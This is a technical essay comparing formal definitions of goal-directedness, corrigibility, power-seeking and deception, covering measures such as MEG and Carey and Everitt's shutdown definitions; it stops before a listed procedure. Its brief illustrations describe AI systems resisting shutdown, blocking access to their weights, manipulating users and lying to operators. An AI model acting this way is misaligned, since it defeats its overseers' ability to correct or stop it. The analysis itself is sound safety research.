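# Do Independent Formal Definitions of Goal-Directedness and Corrigibility Converge?

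## What it means for two definitions to agree

AI safety researchers describe AI systems as goal-directed, corrigible, power-seeking or deceptive when they discuss how such systems could cause harm. These words come from ordinary talk about people and animals, and none has a settled technical meaning. Researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of each, often several for the same word. Some definitions that look quite different cover the same systems, while others that share a name classify simple cases differently. This matters because a theorem about one definition carries over to another only where the two agree. Definitions can also agree because they draw on the same sources.

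### The four notions, and why researchers want them exact

Roughly, a system is goal-directed if it acts to bring something about. A commuter who finds the usual street closed and takes another one to the station is goal-directed in this sense. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a language model that tries to block administrator access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

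In everyday use, a corrigible person is someone who can be corrected or reformed (*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020), such as an apprentice who takes criticism and does the work again. The technical use goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. When a user asks it to stop, it might open a new chat window and carry on.

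*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives its owner power, and a physically restrained person has little. The paper's AI example comes from Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet, including its people, into computing resources. Deception is the most familiar of the four, as when a seller hides a car's accident from the buyer. An AI system might likewise falsely tell its operators that switching it off would be dangerous. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lists deception among the behaviours that even apparently benign goals can produce, because deception helps to achieve those goals.

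One reason to define these notions exactly is to settle disputes. Some researchers expected intelligent machines to seek power, and others replied that this projected human instincts onto them. Turner and colleagues defined "power" as a quantity in a mathematical model, which makes it possible to prove in which environments most goals favour acquiring it. Another reason is to compare proposals for controllable AI, which Carey and Everitt found hard to do while the field lacked a clear definition of corrigibility. A third is to regulate AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that sorts systems into levels of intentionality, which serve as thresholds for risk management. Researchers still don't agree on the terms, however. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility,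 had to set its own definitions of "agency" and "autonomy" because there was no consensus.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one *explication*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he judged an explication by its exactness, its similarity to the original concept, its fruitfulness and its simplicity, and his method allows several explications of one concept. Two definitions of corrigibility can therefore differ without either being a mistake. Problems arise when an argument switches from one definition to the other unnoticed. Carnap's example was the word "confirm", which can mean that the evidence makes a hypothesis probable or only that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Carl Hempel had derived the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other from principles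 that looked plausible. The derivation fails because some of the principles hold for one meaning and some for the other.

### The formal tools

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example that introduces most of the machinery. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. A **causal graph** represents this with three variables, S for the side where the cheese lies, D for the direction the mouse moves, and T for whether it gets the cheese. Each arrow in the graph stands for a direct causal influence. One arrow runs from S to D, because the mouse reacts to what it sees, and two more run from S and D to T. Each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it, and the probability of the whole scene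 is the product P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D).

An **intervention**, written do(D = left), sets a variable from outside. It removes the factor P(D | S) from the formula, since the mouse's direction no longer depends on the cheese. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, an onlooker who sees it go left can infer that the cheese is on the left and that the mouse will get it. An experimenter who moves the mouse left learns nothing about where the cheese is, and the mouse gets the cheese half the time. Carey and Everitt rely on this distinction when they define obedience. They require the system to shut down under do(request = shut down), which includes situations where the human would not have asked it to.

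The graph becomes a **causal influence diagram** when some variables are marked as decisions and others as utilities, with the rest left as chance events. Here D becomes a square, for a decision, and a diamond attached to T represents utility. A **policy** specifies how the mouse chooses, which the diagram leaves open. It is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a system can observe, such as "go towards the cheese with probability 0.8". A **utility function** assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system is taken to prefer, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The expected utility of the 0.8 policy is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

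For systems that act repeatedly, researchers mostly use a **Markov decision process** (MDP), a model of states, actions and transition probabilities in which a policy chooses an action at each step. It usually includes a reward r at each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Researchers can rank policies by their value, which is the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Causal influence diagrams can represent MDPs, so a definition stated for these diagrams also applies to MDPs.

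### Grades of agreement

A **separating case** is a system or situation to which one definition applies and another does not. How much it weakens a claim that the definitions agree depends on how strong the claimed agreement is.

| Grade | What holds | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence in every model | The definitions apply to exactly the same systems in every model of a stated class | One separating case anywhere in the class |
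| Equivalence under conditions | They apply to the same systems wherever certain stated conditions hold | A separating case that meets the conditions |
| One-way implication | Every system that satisfies A also satisfies B | A system that satisfies A without B |
| Same ordering | Two scores rank every pair of cases alike | A pair in opposite order, or a tie on one score only |
| Same verdicts on a list | The definitions agree on each of a set of test cases | Disagreement on a case in the list |
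| Correlation | In some sample, high values of one score tend to go with high values of the other | A larger or differently drawn sample without the association |

The order is rough. Implication concerns yes-or-no definitions and ordering concerns scores, so neither contains the other.

The standard example of full equivalence comes from logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact substitute for the informal idea of a calculation that a person could do by rote. Church's used repeated substitution in formulas, and Turing's used an abstract machine. Turing then proved that the two cover the same functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) limits this result to functions of positive integers and adds that the two proposals still differ in meaning, since only Turing's concerns machines. Equivalence also does not show that either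 formal concept captures the informal one. Emil Post criticised Church for presenting the match between the formal and informal concepts as a definition rather than a hypothesis that needed continual checking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes between definitions that have no actual counterexamples, those that have no possible counterexamples, and those that give the term its right sense. "Water is H₂O" has no possible counterexample, yet "water" and "H₂O" differ in sense. Similarly, a proof that two definitions are equivalent in every model of a class rules out possible counterexamples within that class, but doesn't show that the definitions have the same sense.

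Corrigibility illustrates the two grades below full equivalence. Carey and Everitt define *shutdown instructability*: the system obeys shutdown requests, ensures that the human makes them when needed, and can always be switched off without harm. They also define *shutdown alignment*: the system shuts down whenever that is better for the human, whether or not anyone told it to. They proved that shutdown instructability implies shutdown alignment. The converse fails for a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user really wants. A weakened converse holds under four conditions, one of which is that the system remains uncertain about the human's values. The manipulative chatbot knows those values, so it is a counterexample to full equivalence but not to either theorem.

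### Why a short list of cases proves little

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean. Let score A give 1 point for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, and let score B give 1 point for each room.

| Policy | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
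| Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 2 |
| All three rooms | 5.5 | 3 |
| Kitchen only | 3 | 1 |

Anyone who tested only the policies in the top three rows would find perfect agreement. The kitchen breaks it: on score A, cleaning the kitchen alone beats cleaning the attic and bedroom, and on score B it loses to them. Correlation hides the problem even better. Across all eight possible choices of rooms the two scores have a correlation of about 0.91, and of the 28 pairs of policies they reverse exactly one, the pair just described. (Six more pairs tie on score B and differ on score A.)

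Skalse and colleagues considered any reward function and any finite list of policies, at least two of which differ in how often they take some action in some state. They proved that there is always a second reward function that distinguishes some policies on the list and never reverses the first one's ranking there, but does not order the list in the same way. Over the set of *all* policies, by contrast, two reward functions that never reverse each other must give the same ordering, unless one of them values every policy equally. This is because the value of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state (with later visits discounted), so policies can be treated as points in a space and a reward function as a direction in which value rises. If two directions differ, some small step goes up along one and down along the other. The full set of policies contains two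 points separated by such a step, but a finite list may not. The set of nearly optimal policies also contains such pairs, so restricting attention to it does not help.

The theorem covers reward functions, and measures of goal-directedness need not be weighted sums of that kind. Even so, two such measures can also agree on a list of policies and disagree on others. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one predicts a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. MEG is 0 for a mouse that moves at random, 0.19 for one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 for one that always does. Expected utility puts them in the same order, at 0, 0.6 and 1. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the lowest possible expected utility, −1, and a MEG of 0.69, because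 its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. Adding more mice that approach the cheese at a fixed rate of half the time or more would not have exposed this disagreement, but adding one that did worse than chance would.

### Definitions of different types

Some definitions cannot be compared directly because they produce different kinds of result. Carnap noted that scientific concepts often develop from a classification ("warm") through a comparison ("warmer than") to a number (25 degrees), and definitions of goal-directedness exist at all three stages. MacDermott and colleagues contrast their numerical measure with earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, which only divides systems into agents and non-agents. The levels in Chiappetta and Mahari's test fall between a classification and a numerical measure. Its scale for purpose runs from 0 (purely reactive behaviour) to 4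 (self-directed agency sustained across contexts), but the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

Comparing a numerical definition with a yes-or-no definition requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can determine whether the two agree. The 80% mouse is goal-directed if the cut-off for MEG is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5. A fixed cut-off may also be easier to reach in a larger problem, because the maximum of MEG rises with the number of choices. It is 0.69 for a single two-way choice and 1.39 for two such choices in a row.

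Definitions also differ in what they apply to. MEG applies to a policy, relative to a utility function and a causal model. Turner and colleagues' measure of power applies to a state, relative to a distribution of possible goals, while their definition of *seeking* power applies to an action compared with another action. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, treats corrigibility as a property of goals, whereas Soares and colleagues treated it as a property of systems. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. If they are right, two researchers could apply the same definition to the same language model and reach opposite results because they drew different causal graphs. A separating case therefore has to hold the formal model fixed.

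Definitions are hardest to translate into one another when they involve people. Carey and Everitt state that shutdown instructability is a joint property of the system and a particular human. A program that waits for instructions and obeys them may qualify with an attentive user and fail, with the same code, with a user who ignores every warning. To compare this with a definition that concerns the system alone, one must first specify which humans count. If every possible user counts, the program fails because some users are careless, and if only its actual operator counts, it can stop being corrigible when a different operator takes over.

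## Goal-directedness as what a goal predicts about behaviour

Many formal measures of goal-directedness start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. People take the *physical stance* when they use the laws of physics and what they know about the system's materials. They take the *design stance* when they assume that the system works as its maker intended, as they do when they expect an alarm clock to ring. They take the *intentional stance* when they treat the system "as if it were a rational agent", ascribe beliefs and desires to it, and predict that it will do what best serves those desires given those beliefs. Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour well, whatever its inner workings.

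*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics describes a falling stone better than saying it "wants" to reach the ground, which doesn't explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The third example is a game-playing computer, which the paper illustrates with the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal, even when the network reacts to the board without searching ahead.

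This idea is hard to quantify because every behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, we can define a function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else, and by that standard even a stone is a perfect agent. A useful measure therefore has to exclude or penalise such invented goals. It also has to test whether the goal predicts behaviour better than an alternative description does, and to model how a system that pursues a goal imperfectly would behave.

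Working in Dennett's tradition, Biehl and Virgo ask in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) whether a system's dynamics are consistent with a rational agent's. They take a machine with internal states and a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. They then check whether the internal states can stand for beliefs about the hidden part, and whether the machine acts optimally given those beliefs. This test gives a yes-or-no answer and needs no rival description of the system, whereas the four measures below all compare predictions.

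### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues set two families of explanation against each other. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* is a system that pursues a utility function. An observer who has seen a sequence of inputs x and outputs y, and who began with even odds, should assign the probability

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

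Here M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x) is the probability of the outputs if the system is a device. The sum runs over all devices d under consideration, d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce these outputs, and w_d is the device's prior weight. Similarly, M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x) is the probability of the outputs if the system is an agent, where u runs over utility functions and π_u is the policy of an agent that pursues u. Real agents make mistakes, so an agent following π_u picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since the observer does not know ε, the formula averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

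The mouse from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose that someone watches ten runs, with the cheese five times on each side, and that the mouse goes towards it in four out of five runs on each side. Let the agent family contain a single goal, reaching the cheese. The probability of the observed moves is then 1/495. Let the device family consist of reaction rules with one unknown probability of moving left when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right. These give 1/900, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.65. It would be 0.77 if the mouse had gone towards the cheese all ten times. The devices can describe this behaviour perfectly well, but they need two unknown numbers where the agent needs one. (For the same reason, a mouse that found the cheese in only five of the ten runs could still get about 0.57.)

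Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon. The devices reacted to their own last move and the contents of the square in front of them. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each description assigns to the path, so lower values mean a better fit.

| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent | P(agent) |
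|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The verdicts match intuition, but the one for the random path needs careful interpretation. Guessing each of its 100 moves with probability 1/4 would give a negative log-likelihood of 138.6, so neither description predicts the path better than chance. The method classifies the system as a device with probability 0.92 only because it has no third option.

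Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a second. It scored 64.5 as the path of a device, 92.1 as that of an agent with a fixed goal, and 30.3 as that of an agent that may occasionally change its goal, where a lower score means a better fit. So the observer would class the path as an agent's only if agents are allowed to change goals.

The choice of devices matters even more. One natural choice admits every computable rule and gives each the weight 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its program. This is Solomonoff's prior, a standard formal version of the preference for simple hypotheses. But some of those programs are interpreters that read in a goal, work out the best action and take it. Any agent is therefore also a device, with the interpreter adding a fixed number of bits to its program, so no behaviour can favour the agent description by more than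 a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises long computations. This creates the opposite problem, because it does not penalise the planning in the agent description, and almost anything may then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, but the size of that correction is chosen by hand and does not follow from Dennett's idea.

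### Gain over chance

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the choice of devices by comparing the goal with pure chance. Their measure is

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ].

In this formula, π is the policy under study, U is the utility function, and D is any of the system's decisions. Pa_D is what the system observes when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows π. The first logarithm scores how well a model policy π′ predicts the actual choice, and the second is the score of a uniform guess.

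For each attainable level of expected utility, the set of model policies Π_U contains the most random policy that attains it. This way, a prediction assumes only that the system pursues U with a given degree of success. In an MDP, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q measures how much utility the action leads to and β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour. A negative β describes a system that works against U.

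For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the utilities are +1 and −1, so the model approaches the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). Setting this to 0.8 gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = log 2 ≈ 0.69, using natural logarithms. The model's average log score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores log ½ = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. For the mouse that always goes towards the cheese, β goes to infinity, the log score rises to 0, and MEG is 0.69.

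The best model approaches the cheese exactly as often as the mouse does because the log score peaks where their expected utilities are equal. As β increases, the log score changes at a rate equal to the mouse's expected utility minus the model's. Both expected utilities are 0.6 here. The paper labels the model policy with 0.8, which is its probability of approaching the cheese, not its expected utility. This also gives a practical way to compute the best β, which is to adjust it in small steps until the two expected utilities are equal.

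MacDermott and colleagues proved four properties of MEG:

- **Scale invariance.** Replacing U by aU + b, with a not zero, leaves MEG unchanged. The choice of units for utility is arbitrary, so a measure should not depend on it. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 fails here. It gives the mouse that never misses a log score of −0.13, and doubling the utilities changes this to −0.018.
- **Bounds.** MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy always belongs to Π_U. It is 0 for a system that acts uniformly at random. It is at most the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions, and a policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one.
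- **No goal-directedness without influence.** If the decisions cannot affect U, all policies have the same expected utility, the most random of them is the uniform one, and MEG is 0.
- **Pseudo-terminal goals.** Suppose that the decisions affect a variable T only by way of other variables S. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. For any utility function on T, one can assign to each value of S the average utility that follows from it, and every policy then does equally well on both functions.

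The last property means that an observer does not have to wait for the final outcome. If a system has goals for next week, and its actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will also appear to have goals for tomorrow.

Because *a* can be negative, scale invariance also explains why the mouse that always runs away scores high. MacDermott and colleagues accept this score, reasoning that always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. They also mention a signed version, in which any policy that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

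An observer often does not know which utility function to test. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, the observer can compute MEG as the maximum over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen variables. The choice of variables also addresses the problem of invented goals. If the variables include the system's own actions and the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. To avoid this, the observer has to leave out the actions and choose variables that describe something in the world, such as the cheese.

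MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, and must avoid a cliff along the top row. It gets +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. In one experiment, the goal region grew from one square to four, and they measured the MEG of an optimal policy for each size. "Known utility" is MEG for the actual reward. "Unknown utility" is the highest MEG that a small neural network found among utility functions on the grid.

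| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues write that goal-directedness towards the actual reward fell as the task became easier, but it fell only from one goal square to three and rose again at four. They do not explain the rise, which cannot be noise because the known-utility calculation involves no randomness. Their general explanation for the fall still seems right. When many policies do well on a reward, doing well on it is weaker evidence of a goal. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. With one goal square, the search over many utility functions found a lower score than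 the actual reward alone gives, which is 37.8. If the class of utility functions includes that reward, the true maximum must be at least 37.8, so the search fell short. MacDermott and colleagues do warn that the search yields only a lower bound.

In the other experiment, they replaced a share ε of a good policy's actions. MEG for the actual reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 at ε = 0.5, while the unknown-utility scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The scores for the actual reward are surprisingly low next to the optimal policies' 16.8 or more. One plausible reason is that a few stray steps beside the cliff lose so much reward that the policy earns little more than a far more random one would. The matching model then has a low β.

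A system can thus have a low MEG because it lacks ability or because it lacks a goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate these two causes. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they measure goal-directedness relative to a system's abilities and found that it differs from performance in language models.

### Charging for the complexity of the goal

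Instead of restricting which variables a goal may concern, one can charge for complicated goals. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of this kind in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents:

g(π) = sup_{U, M} [ min_{π′} K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π.

K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. U is a computable utility function on the system's whole history of actions and observations, with values between 0 and 1. M is a universal programming language that represents the system's beliefs. It determines a Solomonoff prior over environments, in which shorter programs in M are more probable, and the expected utilities use this prior. "Sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum where there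 is one. The score is high if there is a simple combination of goal and beliefs under which only complicated policies do as well as π.

Under this definition, inventing a goal to fit π does not make π count as more goal-directed. A function that rewards exactly what π does takes about as many bits to write down as π itself. Since π is also one of the policies that do well on that function, the difference is about zero or less.

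Kosoy lists some easily checked properties of the score. It is infinite for AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent that maximises expected utility under a Solomonoff prior. For a computable policy π, the score is at most about K(π), so we can read it as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Computable policies can score arbitrarily high with nearly every bit contributing to their agency. Changing the reference language for K changes the score by at most a constant.

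A reader of the post objected that some very agentic programs may score low, because explicit optimisation takes little code. In Go, for example, a program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly and needs only a few lines, although it would never finish in practice. The simplest policy that wins as often as a champion is therefore very short, so the champion scores low for the goal of winning. Kosoy agreed that this is a limitation, called the measure a toy model, and expects a realistic version to count computing time as well as program length.

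Kosoy also wrote down two variants. The first, g′, replaces K, the length of the simplest equally good policy, with log(1/p), where p is the probability that a randomly drawn policy does as well, with shorter programs more likely to be drawn. The second, g″, also averages over goals instead of taking the best one. Up to a constant, g is at least as large as g′, because the simplest equally good policy alone contributes about 2^(−K) to p and the others can only add to it. g″ is also at least as large as g′. When Kosoy wrote the post, it was an open problem whether even these three definitions, all by the same person, agree up to a constant.

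A high score does not show which goal a system has. Kosoy had conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be locally the same apart from scale. A reader's question led to a counterexample in which the functions differ only after an action that the policy never takes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter who can change the environment can in principle identify the goal, provided that the system acts optimally, generalises perfectly to new environments and hides nothing from the observer.

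### Counting the goals that a policy serves

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and the methods of the previous sections had so far been tried only on small grids. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that researchers could estimate for larger systems. They compare three ways of drawing a policy at random:

- **Uniform policy sampling (UPS)** picks any policy, each with the same probability.
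- **Uniform reward sampling (URS)** picks a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it.
- **Uniform sparsity sampling (USS)** does the same, but gives rewards to only some states or transitions and next to nothing to the rest.

The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

G(π₀) = P(π = π₀ | URS) / P(π = π₀ | UPS).

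A ratio above 1 means that π₀ is optimal for more reward functions than a typical policy is. Sparse rewards replace Kosoy's simple goals, because a reward function that concerns few states is quicker to specify. Xu and Rivera also expect sparse rewards to favour far-sighted policies, which have to plan across many steps without reward.

The mouse has four deterministic policies: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left and always go right. UPS picks each with probability 1/4. Suppose that URS draws one random reward for getting the cheese and another for missing it. Going towards the cheese is then optimal half the time and going away from it is optimal the other half, so G is 2 for these two policies and 0 for the others. If URS instead draws a separate reward for each combination of the cheese's side and the mouse's move, all four policies are optimal equally often, and each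 has a G of 1. Xu and Rivera allow rewards on states or on transitions, and for the mouse this choice determines whether G differs between the policies.

Nobody can list all reward functions in a large problem, so Xu and Rivera estimate G indirectly. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced each policy. If the classifier assigns a policy probability p of coming from URS, Bayes' theorem gives G = p / (1 − p).

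Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 randomly generated deterministic MDPs with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the system can always stay where it is. Half the policies were optimal for some reward function and half were random. The most useful clue was whether a policy stays in the same state forever, which random policies do more often. The second most useful was the number of other states within reach along its path. Xu and Rivera chose these clues because Turner and colleagues had linked them to power-seeking. The clues' success supports the earlier result that optimal policies tend to keep options open, but it is weak evidence that G captures goal-directedness in particular. The method also depends on the structure of the environment. When they drew the transition probabilities at random, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which leaves G little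 to measure. In the original MDPs, their classifiers could not reliably tell sparse rewards from dense ones.

Xu and Rivera then moved to a simulated taxi with 500 states, where one of their checks failed. They altered 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no longer pursued any long-term value, but the classifiers rated these policies about as goal-directed as before. Further tests suggested that the classifiers were mostly tracking how often a policy stays in the same state. They describe the taxi results as inconclusive.

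In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023 and that has long been surpassed, on school mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token, which the researchers treated as a dense reward, and others from only one or ten random tokens per text, which they treated as a sparse reward. A classifier trained on the networks' internal activations learned to tell the copies apart on one set of problems. It also correctly ranked copies trained on another set, with one-token training as the sparsest, then ten tokens, then all tokens. Its accuracy was above 70% for the dense case. The spread of the training signal therefore leaves a detectable trace, at least within a single model, but the experiment does not show that this trace has to do with goals. Nobody computed G for these networks or identified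 a reward function that they pursue, and Xu and Rivera note that the classifier may have learned peculiarities of the fine-tuning process.

### One template, four measures

In an appendix headed "Mathematical equivalences", Xu and Rivera rewrite the measures of Orseau and colleagues and of Kosoy in their own notation. MEG is not part of that comparison, but one can add it. Most of the measures then turn out to be versions of a single formula:

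score = log [ Σ_u w(u) · q_u(behaviour) ] − log b(behaviour).

The weights w(u) are a prior over goals. The term q_u, a model of imperfect pursuit, is the probability of the behaviour if the system pursues u. The baseline b is the probability of the behaviour under the rival description.

| Measure | Prior over goals | Imperfect pursuit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Weighted sum over a chosen set | Best action except with probability ε, averaged over ε | Mixture of reaction rules |
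| Xu and Rivera | Random rewards, dense or sparse | Optimal or nearly optimal policy | Random policies, or policies for dense rewards |
| MacDermott and colleagues | One given goal, or the best in a class | Most random policy with the same success | Uniformly random actions |
| Kosoy, variant g′ | Best goal after subtracting its complexity | Anything that does at least as well | Random programs, short ones favoured |

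The closest match is between the first two rows. The posterior odds of Orseau and colleagues, P(agent) / P(device), equal M_g / M_d, and G is a ratio of the same kind. To get from G to these odds, Xu and Rivera replace their own random rewards with weighted utility functions, their optimal policies with ε-greedy ones, and their uniform baseline with a mixture of devices. If both measures use the same three components and are applied to the same behaviour, they are identical.

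Kosoy's measure fits less well because it captures only how hard it is to do as well as the policy, not the probability that a goal-seeking system would produce the behaviour. Xu and Rivera summarise the score as roughly the complexity of the simplest goal that describes the policy well, but this cannot be right, because the formula subtracts that complexity.

g′ and MEG are nevertheless related. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring how likely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and for repeated independent choices one can make this exact. A mouse that moves at random has about a 6 in 10 billion chance of finding the cheese in at least 80 of 100 runs. As the number of runs n grows, the probability of reaching 80% shrinks roughly like e^(−0.19n), and 0.19 is the MEG of a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. So if one fixes the goal in g′, drops the penalty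 for the goal's complexity and draws the rival policies uniformly, g′ for a better-than-chance policy equals MEG multiplied by the number of runs, apart from terms that grow more slowly.

The appendix shows that the measures coincide when they are given the same ingredients, but their original definitions use different ones. This falls well short of equivalence, because the appendix does not prove that any two of the measures, as originally defined, apply to the same systems or even rank them alike.

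The choice of baseline alone can greatly change the result. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese in all 100 runs, half of them on each side. Its total MEG is 69 and grows with every run. Against the reaction rules used earlier, the log odds in favour of an agent are only 3.2, because "go to the side where the cheese is" is itself a reaction rule. The logarithm of G stays at 0.69, since G depends on the policy and not on the number of runs. Kosoy's score stays within a few bits of the length of a very short program. All four measures can count the mouse as goal-directed to some degree, but the strength of the evidence ranges from overwhelming to almost none.

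The measures also combine goals differently. One uses a weighted sum, so each added goal takes weight from the others. If someone adds 999 equally weighted goals that make the 100 runs very unlikely, the odds in favour of an agent fall by a factor of 1,000, and the probability drops from 0.96 to about 0.03. MEG takes the maximum over goals, which cannot fall when goals are added. An observer who includes more goals because they are unsure which one a system has will therefore lower its score under the weighted sum, but will raise it or leave it unchanged under MEG.

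Finally, the measures cover different parts of the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues score a single observed path. MEG averages over the situations that the policy brings about, and Xu and Rivera count the policy's action in every state, including states it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in unreached states have the same MEG but may have different values of G. Conversely, MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if they differ at the first step and then spend their time in different regions. They suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour when the environment changes while a spurious one stops, and that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use to define agents could tell the two apart.

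## Goal-directedness as adaptation or inner structure

The measures described so far score what a system does in the circumstances where it was observed, but good results in one setting can be an accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. Other researchers look inside the system for beliefs, goals or a search process.

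### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues also use a mouse example. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses a direction, D. The floor is icy, so its position X matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the utility U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. Going right therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two success probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

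To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a **mechanism variable**, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the probable location of the cheese, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Their procedure for finding agents then has four steps:

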